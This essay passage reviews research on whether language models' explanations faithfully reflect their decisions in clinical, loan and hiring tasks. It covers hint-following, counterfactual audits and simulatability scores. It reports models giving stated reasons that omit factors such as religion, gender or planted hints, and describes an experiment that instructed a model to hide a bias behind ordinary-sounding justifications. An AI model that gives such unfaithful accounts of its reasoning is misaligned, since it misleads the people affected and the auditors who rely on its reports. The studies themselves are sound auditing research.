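Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam also favor thorough testing, but their paper *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021) focuses on the explanations themselves. In their example, a map highlights part of a lung in an X-ray with pneumonia. The highlighted area contains the cloudy patch that a radiologist would look for, but also the edge of the heart and the texture of the image. The map doesn't show which of these the model used, and doctors will tend to assume it was the one they would have used. The X-ray studies support both of Ghassemi and colleagues' conclusions: doctors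 can't use current tools to judge whether to trust one particular decision, but the tools can help developers find faults across many cases.

The asthma rule is harder for London's argument to accommodate. A clinical trial might have exposed the rule, but only by sending people with asthma home and counting how many died. If few of the participants had asthma, the average result could still have looked good. Reading the rule revealed the problem at no cost and put nobody at risk. X-ray models also differ from aspirin, because a tablet is the same in New York and Indiana, while a network that relies on the scanner performs worse when it is used at another hospital. London's demand for testing in the specific use partly addresses this, but a hospital may later replace its scanner, which could make the test results out of date.

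Unlike the people in the study, a woman with pneumonia might take arthritis drugs that suppress her immune system and can keep her temperature down during a serious infection. If her temperature is 37.5°C, it falls within the 36°C to 40°C range that Caruana's model counts as low risk. None of the model's 46 features records the drugs she takes, so its prediction may favor sending her home.

A trial that included hardly anyone like her provides very little evidence about her, however good its average result. A highlighted X-ray wouldn't help either, because the problem isn't in the image. But a doctor who can see that her temperature lowered her score will know to discount it. The criticism by Ghassemi and colleagues doesn't apply here, because it concerns tools meant to explain an unreadable model afterwards, and this doctor is reading the model itself.

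London could reply that the doctor's correction is itself an untested theory. It is, but so is the assumption that the score applies to the patient, and she needs a decision today. Trials should be the main reason for trusting a medical model, but for a patient the trials didn't cover, faithful reasons matter a lot. If the model can't provide them, her doctor should give its prediction much less weight than the trial results would suggest.

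### A correct rationale that the model did not use

Even a rationale that satisfies every expert may not be faithful. Suppose a language model reads the notes on a man with chest pain and diagnoses a blood clot in his lung. It cites his fast pulse, his low oxygen level and the long flight he took last week. These details are accurate, and a panel of lung specialists agrees that they strongly support the diagnosis. But the notes also mention that another doctor has already started him on a blood thinner, and the model may have worked out the diagnosis from that. If so, it would probably miss the same kind of clot in a patient nobody has treated yet. The specialists can't discover this by grading the rationale more carefully, because its medical reasoning is sound. They would have to delete the line about the blood thinner and run the model again to see whether the diagnosis changes.

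## Changing the facts of a case and checking the stated reasons

Anyone who can use a language model can delete the line about the blood thinner and run the model again, because this test doesn't require seeing inside the model. If the diagnosis changes, the line probably mattered, and a faithful explanation should have mentioned it.

The same test works on loan decisions. Suppose our bank replaces its scorecard with a language model, and an auditor suspects that the model marks down renters. She runs one file twice, changing only whether the applicant rents or owns her home, and compares the decisions and the stated reasons. If the decision changes and neither set of reasons mentions housing, the reasons are incomplete. If the model cites renting when it refuses the renter but refuses the homeowner too, either the stated reason was false or something else in the file was enough for a refusal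 on its own.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits a factor that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites one that didn't. In its example, a model has to choose the better nurse between a 54-year-old man who is intelligent and compassionate and a 26-year-old woman who likes helping people and solves problems well. The model gives the woman a 74 percent chance of being better. An explanation that cited only her problem-solving skills might be true but incomplete, because her age or sex could also have influenced the answer.

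### Hints that models follow without mentioning

Miles Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023. They gave language models multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples in which the right answer was always "(A)". The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong. Their chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer, gave reasons for A but hardly ever mentioned the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test on newer models trained to reason at length, adding hints about the answer to the questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed a hint, its chain of thought mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

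A hint can influence a model's answer in several ways without appearing in its reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that it might lead the model into an argument so bad that the same model would reject it without the hint. It might affect only how the model frames the question at the start or weighs the evidence at the end. Or it might bias every step slightly, so that each sentence could be reasonable even though the chain of thought leaves out the hint's influence.

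More recent models often mention the hint, but in text that users may never see. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models and found 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint to a wrong answer. The model failed to acknowledge the hint anywhere in only 11.8 percent of these cases, but it left the hint out of its answer in more than half. *Lie to Me* (2026) found an extreme example in GPT-OSS-120B, which mentioned hints in 93 percent of its chains of thought and none of its answers, though these figures come from a rough keyword search. A bank that sent applicants only the model's final answer would leave out most of these acknowledgments.

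Hints are a convenient test because the experimenter knows exactly what was planted. But real cases, such as loan applications, don't normally contain hints like these. To find out what a model omits when it explains a real decision, researchers have to guess which ordinary facts are influencing it.

### Searching for unverbalized factors

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the guessing. They looked for what they call unverbalized biases, and by "bias" they mean any systematic shift in decisions, whether or not it is unfair. "Unverbalized factor" is a more neutral name for the same thing. A factor qualifies if it meets two conditions:

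1. Changing it shifts the model's decisions in one direction more often than in the other, by more than chance would explain.
2. In the cases where the decision reversed, the model cites the factor as a reason no more than 30 percent of the time.

Let D⁺ be the set of cases the model approves only in the version with the factor, and D⁻ the set it approves only in the version without it. The first condition is that |D⁺| and |D⁻| differ significantly. The second is that the stated reasons cite the factor in at most 30% (τ = 0.3) of the cases in D⁺ and D⁻ combined. The effect size is (|D⁺| − |D⁻|) / n, where n is the total number of cases.

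The search has five steps.

1. A computer sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 and proposes facts that might sway a prejudiced reader. It doesn't see any of the tested model's answers.
2. Another language model writes two versions of each application, one that adds or strengthens the proposed fact and one that removes or reverses it.
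3. A further model checks whether the two versions differ in anything else that could affect the decision. This step eliminated 235 of 556 proposed facts. One was the length of a resume, because the longer versions also listed more achievements.
4. The tested model decides the original applications, and the program drops any fact that it already cites more than 30 percent of the time.
5. The tested model decides both versions of a sample of applications, which roughly doubles in each round. The program drops facts that the model cites too often in the reversed cases, and facts that have almost no chance of reaching significance.

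The statistical method, McNemar's test, compares pairs of decisions. Suppose the model decides 1,000 applications in both versions, with and without fluent Spanish, and gives the same decision in 900 pairs. Those pairs are no evidence of an effect. In 70 of the others it approves only the version with Spanish, and in 30 only the version without. If Spanish made no difference, the 100 differing pairs should split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 70 to 30 would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The effect is 40 extra approvals in 1,000, or 4 percentage points. Because some facts would pass the test by chance if the program tried enough of them, Arcuschin and colleagues divide the usual 5 percent significance threshold by the number of facts tested.

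They applied the method to seven models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, QwQ-32B and two sizes of Gemma 3. Each model acted as a recruiter, a loan officer and a university admissions officer. The resumes came from Karvonen and Marks, who had also edited models' internal activity to reduce bias in hiring. The loan and university applications were computer-generated from public data.

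| Task | Applications | Unverbalized factors that raised an applicant's chances (number of models) |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | Being a woman (5), a name or affiliation associated with Black Americans (5), fluent Spanish (1) |
| Loans | 2,500 | Being a woman (5), good English (3), formal tone (2), minority race or ethnicity (2), minority religion (1) |
| Admissions | 1,500 | Minority race or ethnicity (4), being a woman (3) |

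The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Every unverbalized effect of gender favored women, and every one of race favored minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for prejudice against these groups, but say they have no direct evidence.

### One sentence about religion

Two versions of one of the loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, rejected one and approved the other. It treated his debts relative to his income as an insurmountable problem when rejecting him, but decided that his creditworthiness outweighed the same debts when approving him. It didn't cite religion as a reason either time.

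Across all the loan applications, the model approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision reversed, religion appeared in its stated reasons 12.4 percent of the time. So in about seven out of eight reversals, someone reading both sets of reasons could have found no sign that religion mattered.

The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect runs from 0.4 to 7.0 points, which looks surprisingly wide for a p-value below one in a million. The likely cause is that Arcuschin and colleagues calculated the intervals with a method meant for two separate groups, which ignores the pairing. This probably also explains why 17 of their 52 intervals include zero even though all 52 factors passed a strict paired test. The direction of the religion effect is therefore more certain than its size.

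The rejected man's letter would look good by the four tests of a justification. He does have the debts, and lenders may consider them. But the debts can't have been sufficient for a refusal, because the model approved the other version of the case, which had the same debts. He couldn't know this, because he would get only one letter.

In another pair of applications, Andre Thompson, a 55-year-old janitor with a stated income of $156,564, asks for $115,486 to buy a motorcycle. When the application listed him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 refused the loan, citing possible fraud and an income suspiciously high for a janitor. When it listed him as African American, the model approved the loan, citing his strong income. Few janitors earn that much, so the suspicion was reasonable, and a bank's reviewer who read only the refusal would probably have thought it well reasoned.

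Models cited many of the facts that affected their decisions, including some with the largest effects. In one test, living close to the job raised a candidate's chances of an interview by 20 points, and the model cited location in every case where the decision was reversed. Arcuschin and colleagues found that good English had an effect of 21.5 points in hiring and appeared in 79 percent of the stated reasons. In loan decisions it had an effect of at most 4.8 points, and the models rarely mentioned it. Reading a chain of thought is therefore worthwhile, but a model that mentions a factor in one task may omit it in another.

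### Planted biases and the limits of the search

To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in Gemma 3 27B. They wrote four instructions for each of 20 facts. Two told the model to favor or penalize the fact secretly, while justifying its decisions by ordinary financial considerations. The other two told it to favor or penalize the fact openly. The method should report only the secret biases. It found 34 of the 40 secret biases, always in the right direction, and reported none of the 40 open ones.

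That is a good result, but the secret instructions told the model *always* to approve or reject on the basis of the planted fact. A bias that strong should be much easier to find than one that changes 3 decisions in 100. The experiment shows that the method can detect concealment, but gives much less evidence about how many small effects it misses. When the researchers repeated the loan search five times on another model, they found a gender effect every time but an ethnicity effect only twice. No two searches found effects in opposite directions.

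The method missed six secret biases, all of which had triggered the citation check, which sometimes mistakes a passing mention for a reason. On 100 examples, the checking model agreed with human readers 84 percent of the time. Most of its mistakes were finding citations where the humans found none, which makes the published list of factors too short.

The definition also counts a model as citing a factor when the model mentions it only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast sometimes noted an applicant's background in a loan decision and called it irrelevant. If the background had in fact changed the decision, the definition would count this false denial as disclosure, though it is surely worse than not mentioning the background at all. Grok had the fewest unverbalized factors of the seven models, and Arcuschin and colleagues describe it as the most transparent, but it may only mention more factors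 than the others.

The 30 percent threshold is also lenient toward models. If a model cites a factor in 40 percent of reversed cases, the search discards that factor as verbalized, although the reasons leave it out in the other 60 percent. This leniency matters when comparing QwQ-32B, which has extra training in reasoning, with a standard model built on the same base. In loan decisions, the citation check removed 97 percent of the significant factors for each model and left three, so the extra training made no visible difference with ordinary facts. Earlier work with planted hints had found that reasoning models acknowledged the hints far more often than standard models did.

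Finally, the search can find only factors that the model proposes, and it does not determine whether a factor is permissible. A lender might defend favoring formal letters as a sign of care, but favoring one religion would be illegal in the United States. An unverbalized factor is evidence that explanations are incomplete, but someone still has to judge, for each factor, whether using it makes the decisions unfair.

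### Counterfactuals that models write themselves

An auditor who wants to know what would have changed a model's decision could ask the model. For example, if a language model rates a patient at high risk of heart disease, a clinician might ask what would make the risk low, and the model might reply that a blood pressure of 110 instead of 135 would. This reply is a counterfactual explanation of the model's own decision, and the clinician can check it by running the altered case in a new conversation.

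Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, checked whether thousands of these counterfactuals were valid and minimal. A counterfactual is valid if the altered case really does get the other decision, and minimal if no smaller change would have been enough. To test for minimality, they needed to know the smallest change that would work, so they kept the cases very simple. The models predicted whether a person earned over $50,000 from age and education, whether a house cost over $1.5 million from its size and numbers of rooms and floors, and whether someone had heart disease from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. Each set contained every combination of the allowed values, between 1,600 and 1,936 cases, so running a model on the whole set showed its decision for every possible case.

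If x is the original case, x′ the model's counterfactual and x* the nearest case with the other decision, the overshoot is

d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

where d is a distance that runs from 0 to 1 across the whole set. A perfect counterfactual scores 0.

When Mayne and colleagues asked the seven models for a counterfactual, they nearly always gave a valid one, but it changed the case far more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 gave a valid counterfactual every time, but on the heart disease data its changes exceeded the minimum by half the width of the whole dataset. When asked what would turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, o3 described the largest house available, with 10,000 square feet and four floors, in 46 percent of cases. On average, the models found the smallest sufficient change less than 3 percent of the time.

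They then asked for the smallest change that would work, and the models overcorrected. On the income task, the share of valid counterfactuals fell from 97 percent to 36 percent because most of the suggested changes were too small to alter the decision. The models found the smallest working change more often than before, but still only about 15 percent of the time, and no model found it in more than 32 percent of cases on any task.

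Either kind of answer would serve our applicant badly. If the answer from the bank's language model was that she would have passed with no debts, a perfect record and a very high salary, it would be true but almost useless. If the answer was to pay off one credit card, she might do so, apply again and be refused. The second answer is worse because it seems to be exactly what she wanted to know.

Mayne and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the failures. Twenty different wordings of the request made little difference to the one model they tested this way. Unstable decisions were not the problem either, since 91 percent of that model's failed counterfactuals on the income task still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. The reasoning models could also measure distance almost perfectly. They seem to lack knowledge of their own behavior. In 30 chains of thought from one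 DeepSeek model, the researchers never saw it try to predict its own decision, and it often wrote about the decision as if another model had made it. Telling it to predict its own decisions raised its success rate on house prices only from 21 to 23 percent.

They point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting its own answers in another conversation, so perhaps nobody should expect it to have learned how. The models they tested are now old, and later ones may do better. But the tasks had only two to four features, and a real loan file has dozens. Instead of relying on the model's guess, a bank can search for a counterfactual by running altered files through the model, as Wachter and colleagues proposed, and send the applicant one it has tested.

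### Stated factors compared with SHAP values

Researchers can also compare a model's stated reasons with attributions, which estimate how much each feature contributed to an output. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, using an attribution method called SHAP and records of about 396,000 loans from the company LendingClub. They gave three small language models the 21 features of a loan and asked for the probability that the borrower would repay it. Separately, they asked each model whether a given feature would help an application, hurt it or make no difference.

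They report this comparison for two features. The models' answers matched the attributions for LendingClub's own grade for each loan. All three models also answered that more debt relative to income hurts the chance of repayment. The attributions agreed for two of them, but for Gemma-2-9B, high debt appeared to raise the estimated chance of repayment.

Gemma may have been wrong about itself, but this is weak evidence. The question asked for a general opinion about debt and lending, so a sensible answer need not describe what the model does with any particular file. The SHAP values could also be wrong. Computing them took about 440 runs of the model for each loan, so AlMarri and colleagues limited the work to 250 loans, four random orders of the features and five comparison cases. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that SHAP values can be no better than random guessing at showing whether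 increasing a feature raises or lowers a model's output. When a self-explanation and an attribution disagree, as they do here, the next step is to change the debt in some real files and see how the estimates change.

The language models also performed worse than a conventional ensemble of decision trees, which reached an AUC of 0.73 on the same loans. Gemma, the best of the three language models, reached 0.67, so a lender with a table of 21 features would have had little reason to use one.

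### Supplying the fact that a model said was missing

A model sometimes explains a rejection by citing a missing fact, as in "The application does not show a stable income." Such a reason is easy to test, because one can add the fact and ask again. Rastogi (2026) did this with a quiz in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, where the "candidates" are possible answers to a question, each with a short profile.

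One question listed six films and asked which of two had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B chose one and explained that it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence to that profile saying the director died in 2010. The sentence was borrowed from another film and was false, but the only reason the model had given was that the information was missing. The model then switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence.

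Any added sentence might have drawn the model's attention to that film, so Rastogi ran three more versions. One added an irrelevant sentence about a season of Chilean football to the same profile. The other two added the same pair of sentences to a film the model hadn't mentioned. None changed the answer in this example.

The pattern was much less clear over hundreds of questions. With three small models and four options per question, there were 25 cases where the edited option won only when it got the missing fact, and 7 where it won only when it got the irrelevant sentence. This odds ratio of 3.57 remained significant after correction for the study's twelve comparisons. With the same models and six options, the split was 32 to 15, which was not significant after correction. With three other models it was 10 to 6, which is too few cases to tell a small effect from none.

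The strongest result came from the *irrelevant* sentence, which had nothing to do with the stated reason. With six options, the model switched to the option with the added sentence 36 times only when Rastogi added it to the option the model had named, and 9 times only when he added it to the unmentioned one. The option that a model names is usually its second choice, so any small change may be enough to change the decision. The missing facts also tended to fit their profiles more smoothly than the irrelevant sentences did. When Rastogi looked only at the third of cases where the two were most similar in how smoothly they fit, the odds ratio in the first group fell to 2 and was no longer significant.

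In about 32 percent of the specific rejections, the model's stated reason was that the profile lacked a fact it plainly contained, which a reader can see is false without rerunning anything. Rastogi also found that an early version of the program that read the models' answers sometimes recorded the option a model had rejected as its choice. If he had not caught this error, he would have reported six significant results instead of four.

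### When a corrected case still fails

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) applied much the same test to medicine. Language models decided whether patients were eligible for clinical trials and gave reasons for each rejection. Another model then rewrote the patient's record so that those reasons no longer applied. The decision changed to "eligible" in only 26.6 to 65.0 percent of cases, depending on the system.

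A clinician who checked a sample of the rewritten records judged about 80 percent of the changes valid. Even if all of them had been valid, finding that a patient was still ineligible would not prove that the stated reason was false. A trial can exclude someone for her age, her kidney function and a drug she takes, each of which is sufficient. Correcting only one of these would leave her ineligible, as with the OR rule.

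Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, asked 20 language models to explain refusals made under written rules for benefits and computer access, so the true grounds for every refusal were known. In one case, a family applying for US public housing had assets above $100,000 and owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough to exclude them, but one model told them only about the assets. That explanation was true, but if the family spent the money and applied again, they would still be refused because of the house. In six of the seven sets of rules, correcting one ground almost never reversed a refusal that had two or more separate grounds.

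This may account for part of the disappointing result on clinical trials, but probably not all of it. The researchers also asked one system to list every change that would make the patient eligible, and it reversed its decision only 57.7 percent of the time when those changes were made. Nearly all the decisions should have reversed if the lists were complete and the records were rewritten correctly. The newest models are better at giving complete lists for written rules. In Arunkumar V's study, the strongest commercial models cited enough of the grounds to make a reversal possible in 92 to 99 percent of refusals that had several.

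The same problem affects the search for unverbalized factors. If a model would refuse an applicant because of either her religion or her debts alone, changing her religion leaves the refusal in place, so comparing the two cases gives no evidence that religion has an effect. Changing a fact can therefore reverse few refusals even when that fact is sufficient for many of them.

### What a single reversal can show

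Suppose a bank's language model refuses an applicant a loan, but approves the same file when a sentence is added saying that she belongs to a minority religion. She may have lost the loan because of religion, but one reversal is not enough to show it.

Chance is part of the trouble, because language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same file can get different decisions on different runs. Arcuschin and colleagues took one answer for each version, with the randomness switched on. This works for measuring an average, because random reversals go both ways and cancel out, but it is unreliable for judging one person's case. In the example with 1,000 applications, 70 reversals favored Spanish speakers and 30 went the other way. If speaking Spanish never hurts an applicant, the 30 must be due to chance, and chance should have produced about 30 of the 70 as well. For any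 one of those 70 people, the probability that Spanish made the difference would then be about four in seven.

The edit itself can also reverse the decision. In the religion example, one version of Miguel Garcia's application gave him a Hindu affiliation. That name and religion are an unusual combination, so the model might have reacted to the oddity, or to the extra sentence, instead of to the religion. Rastogi's result with irrelevant sentences shows that this is a risk when a decision is close.

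A bank could test one applicant's case far better by running each version of her file a hundred times, with several wordings of the sentence about religion and some irrelevant sentences for comparison. If the model approved her in 20 runs out of 100 with her original file, 20 with an irrelevant sentence added, and 45 with the sentence about religion, that would be strong evidence that religion affects how the model treats her file, and an honest account of the refusal would have to mention it. But even with that sentence, the model would still refuse her in most runs, so nobody could tell her that she would have got the loan.

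## Using a model's explanation to predict its other decisions

A faithful explanation of one decision should help a reader predict others, since the grounds that produced one decision will usually produce more like it. A refused loan applicant, for example, can't run her file through the model again and again as the bank can, and has only the letter explaining the decision. If she reads that late payments caused the refusal, she should expect the bank to refuse similar people with the same late payments, and perhaps to approve some without them. If the model keeps doing something else, the explanation was probably false or incomplete.

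An explanation's simulatability is how much it helps somebody predict the model's decisions in other cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a test of faithfulness. Their short summary of the work gives the example of a hiring model whose explanation states that it ignored gender and race. A reader would then expect the model to make the same decision about an otherwise identical candidate of a different gender, and anyone can check whether it does.

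Simulatability tests, which measure how well a model's explanation helps predict its other decisions, are meant to keep working as models improve. The strongest models now rarely follow planted hints, so tests that rely on hints have little left to detect, and Anthropic retired its own hint test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An auditor who uses simulatability also doesn't have to guess in advance which fact an explanation omits.

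### Measuring the improvement

One language model decides a case and explains its decision. A second model, the predictor, receives the case and the decision and predicts what the first would decide in a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The first model then decides the similar case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

Normalized simulatability gain, or NSG, is

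NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

where A₀ is the share of correct guesses without explanations and A₁ the share with them. Suppose accuracy rises from 80 percent to 86 percent. That is a gain of 6 points out of a possible 20, so NSG is 6/20 = 0.30. The same 6 points from a starting accuracy of 60 percent would give 6/40 = 0.15. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means that the explanations didn't help, and a negative value means that they made predictions worse.

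Subtracting A₀ matters because predictors can do well without an explanation. Anyone who knows that a bank refused a man with large debts can guess that it would refuse a similar man with slightly larger ones, so a correct guess in that case isn't evidence that the explanation helped.

### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs of cases

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets. In six of the datasets, the model judges whether a patient has heart disease, whether a woman has diabetes, whether a breast cancer will return, whether an employee will soon leave, whether someone earns over $50,000, or whether a bank's customer will open a savings deposit. The seventh consists of dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. Five language models served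 as predictors, and the results are averaged over all five.

For the six datasets about people, the nearby case was another record from the same data that differed in at most two features. Earlier researchers had mostly edited the text of a case, which can create people who couldn't exist. When Mayne and colleagues tried one such method, it produced a cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. Real records avoid this problem, although the employee records are synthetic and a program generated the road dilemmas.

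Explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models. These are five of them, where 0.6B and 4B stand for 0.6 and 4 billion adjustable numbers:

| Model | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations | Gain in points | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 0.28 |
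| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 0.28 |

The first two rows show the lowest and highest of the 18 scores. The best explanations removed about a third of the predictors' errors. Larger Qwen models scored steadily better than smaller ones, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend with size. The highest-scoring model was a small one that anyone can download. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 more time to reason made little or no difference.

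Average NSG varied greatly by subject, at 0.43 for diabetes but only 0.06 for the road dilemmas. On the road dilemmas, explanations from some small models made predictions less accurate. Gemma 3 12B, for example, scored −0.30.

A small part of the shortfall arises because models answer the same question differently on different runs, and no explanation could help anyone predict that variation. Always predicting Gemma 3 27B's most likely answer would have scored 0.91, while the model's explanations scored 0.35.

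Harry Mayne also led the 2025 study in which models almost never found the smallest change that would reverse their own decisions. The later result looks much more favorable, but it comes from an easier task, in which a predictor only has to judge whether a given change reverses the decision.

### Explanations borrowed from another model

An explanation might help predict a model's other decisions simply because it contains sensible remarks about heart disease or staff turnover, regardless of which model wrote it. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model that had reached the same decision but belonged to a different family.

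In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a poorly paid saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on how recently she had joined the company, and Claude's focused on her low pay for someone of her age and education. A similar employee had been there for three to five years and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Claude predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly guessed the models' decisions about her when given each model's own explanation, but all five were wrong when the explanations were swapped.

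Most cases were probably less clear-cut, because the average difference was small. For the top three models in each family, NSG was between 0.30 and 0.36 with their own explanations and between 0.28 and 0.33 with borrowed ones. The advantage ranged from 0.017 for Gemma to 0.043 for GPT-5. Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves. But borrowed explanations still provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, even though they came from models that hadn't made the decision.

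The explanations may have helped partly by making the predictors less likely to expect a change. When the model kept its answer, predictors without explanations wrongly expected a different one 17 to 39 percent of the time, depending on the predictor. With explanations, this fell to between 12 and 20 percent. A confident argument for the first decision could well make a reader expect the same decision again, whether or not it gives the model's real reasons.

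Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a similar pattern with three small models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. Reading Llama 3 8B's chain of thought made a predictor 24 points more accurate at guessing Llama's answer to another question about the same passage, and on average 18 points more accurate at guessing *other* models' answers. Much of that reasoning was evidently about the passage rather than anything specific to Llama. Explanations that the models wrote after answering added only 3 to 4 points, while quoting the one sentence that an attribution method ranked highest added 10 to 17 points.

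### Explanations that misled every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. This happened in 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, and the smallest models had the highest rates. For GPT-5.2 the rate was 7.7 percent. The count can include cases the predictors would have got wrong anyway, so it probably overstates how often the explanations caused the wrong guesses.

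In one of the road dilemmas, a car carrying four men could either continue into a concrete barrier, killing them, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. Each group consisted of two doctors, an executive and one other person. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier. It explained that both options killed four people and that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into a crossing. Anyone who believed this explanation would expect GPT-5.2 to choose the barrier again if the men and women changed places. In that version, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, which would again kill the men.

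Claude Opus 4.5 made the same pair of choices and gave much the same explanation. Neither model mentioned gender. Each model answered each version only once, so chance could explain a reversal, but the fact that both reversed in the same direction suggests that gender influenced their choices.

A failed prediction shows that an explanation is missing something, but not always what. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned over $50,000 in 1994, citing mainly her job as an executive. It predicted that a divorced Black woman with the same job and education did not. Its explanation of the first prediction discussed women's lower pay but not race or marital status. The women differed in both, so this pair of cases can't show which of them mattered.

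Across all the income cases, highly misleading explanations were about as common when race, sex or age had changed as when they had not, but they were more common when education or occupation had changed. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the main problem is models' difficulty describing how they use relevant facts, rather than concealed social bias.

### From good predictions to faithful explanations

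An unfaithful explanation, one that doesn't give the real cause of a decision, can still be very useful for predicting a model's other decisions. Suppose a bank's model marks people down for living in certain neighborhoods, but its explanations cite low income, and the two usually go together in the bank's records. Suppose also that 100 pairs of similar files received different decisions. Income and neighborhood both differ in 90 of the pairs, and only neighborhood differs in the other 10. A reader who believes the explanations will predict the different decisions in the 90 pairs but miss them in the other 10.

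Pairs drawn from real data are especially forgiving of this mistake, because they preserve the correlations that an edited file would break.

A faithful explanation can also fail to improve predictions. Suppose a bank refuses everyone who has been bankrupt and truthfully gives an applicant that reason. If all the nearby files contain a bankruptcy and the predictor had already predicted refusals without the explanation, the explanation scores zero. In other cases, a reader needs further knowledge to apply a true explanation. Mayne and colleagues repeat an older example of a model that rates a hummingbird as heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. To predict whether it would rate a pea as heavy as a dollar bill, a reader has to know the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight.

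The gain also depends on the reader. The two strongest predictors gained about 5 points from explanations, while the other three gained 11 or 12, though the explanations the stronger predictors read were no less faithful. People may gain even less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 percent and their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Hong and Roth caution that an explanation can improve predictions even if it is a persuasive story the model composed after answering.

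Results also vary with the cases that researchers choose. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used a program to search models' replies to real users' prompts for unexpected behavior. The program then edited the prompts and collected 30 replies to each version to find the cause. Gemma 3 27B misdescribed what a short piece of code does in 26 of 30 replies. When the program renamed two of the code's variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one reply.

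In another case, Qwen3-8B was asked to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time and gave the show's popularity as the reason in its chain of thought. The show was first on the list. When the show was last instead, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 replies.

Karvonen and colleagues asked two Qwen models to explain unexpected behavior of this kind, and the models' explanations did not help predictors at all. The researchers suggest that their result may differ from Mayne and colleagues' because classifying people from a short list of facts is different from making strange mistakes on open-ended requests. Most loan decisions resemble the classification task, but applicants who challenge a refusal are probably more likely than others to have encountered unexpected behavior.

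Developers can train models to do better on such tests. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded models for reasoning that let another model predict their answers. The other model became 35 points better at telling whether a planted hint had changed the answer, but its predictions on more general questions improved by 2 points. A developer that reports a high score should therefore also report how closely the test cases resembled the training cases.

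### Judging explanations by their usefulness

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper from July 2026, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues question whether existing methods can measure the faithfulness of self-explanations at all. They focus mainly on tests that alter the input and observe the output. They leave out simulatability because, they say, it derives from faithfulness and plausibility. They argue that the tests depend on three assumptions, which Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg identified in a 2020 paper, and that language models violate all three.

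1. Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. But even a single language model can give different answers and different explanations on different runs.
2. A model makes similar decisions about similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. But deleting a comma can change a language model's answer, so inputs that look the same to a person may not be similar for the model.
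3. Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. But a language model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. Some models still predict the sentiment of a text after researchers have removed every word that expresses it.

These are good reasons to test carefully. Repeating each run deals with much of the first problem, and adding irrelevant edits for comparison, as Rastogi did, helps with the second. The third is a smaller obstacle. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that if removing the words cited in an explanation doesn't change the decision, this can be evidence that the explanation was unfaithful.

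They propose that researchers also judge self-explanations by their actionability, meaning how well the explanations help people make and act on informed decisions. A language model could explain an attribution tool's output in plain words, with a further check that it hasn't invented anything. It could also give a doctor the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to her. Researchers would then measure whether doctors decide more accurately or quickly with this help, but the paper reports no such experiment.

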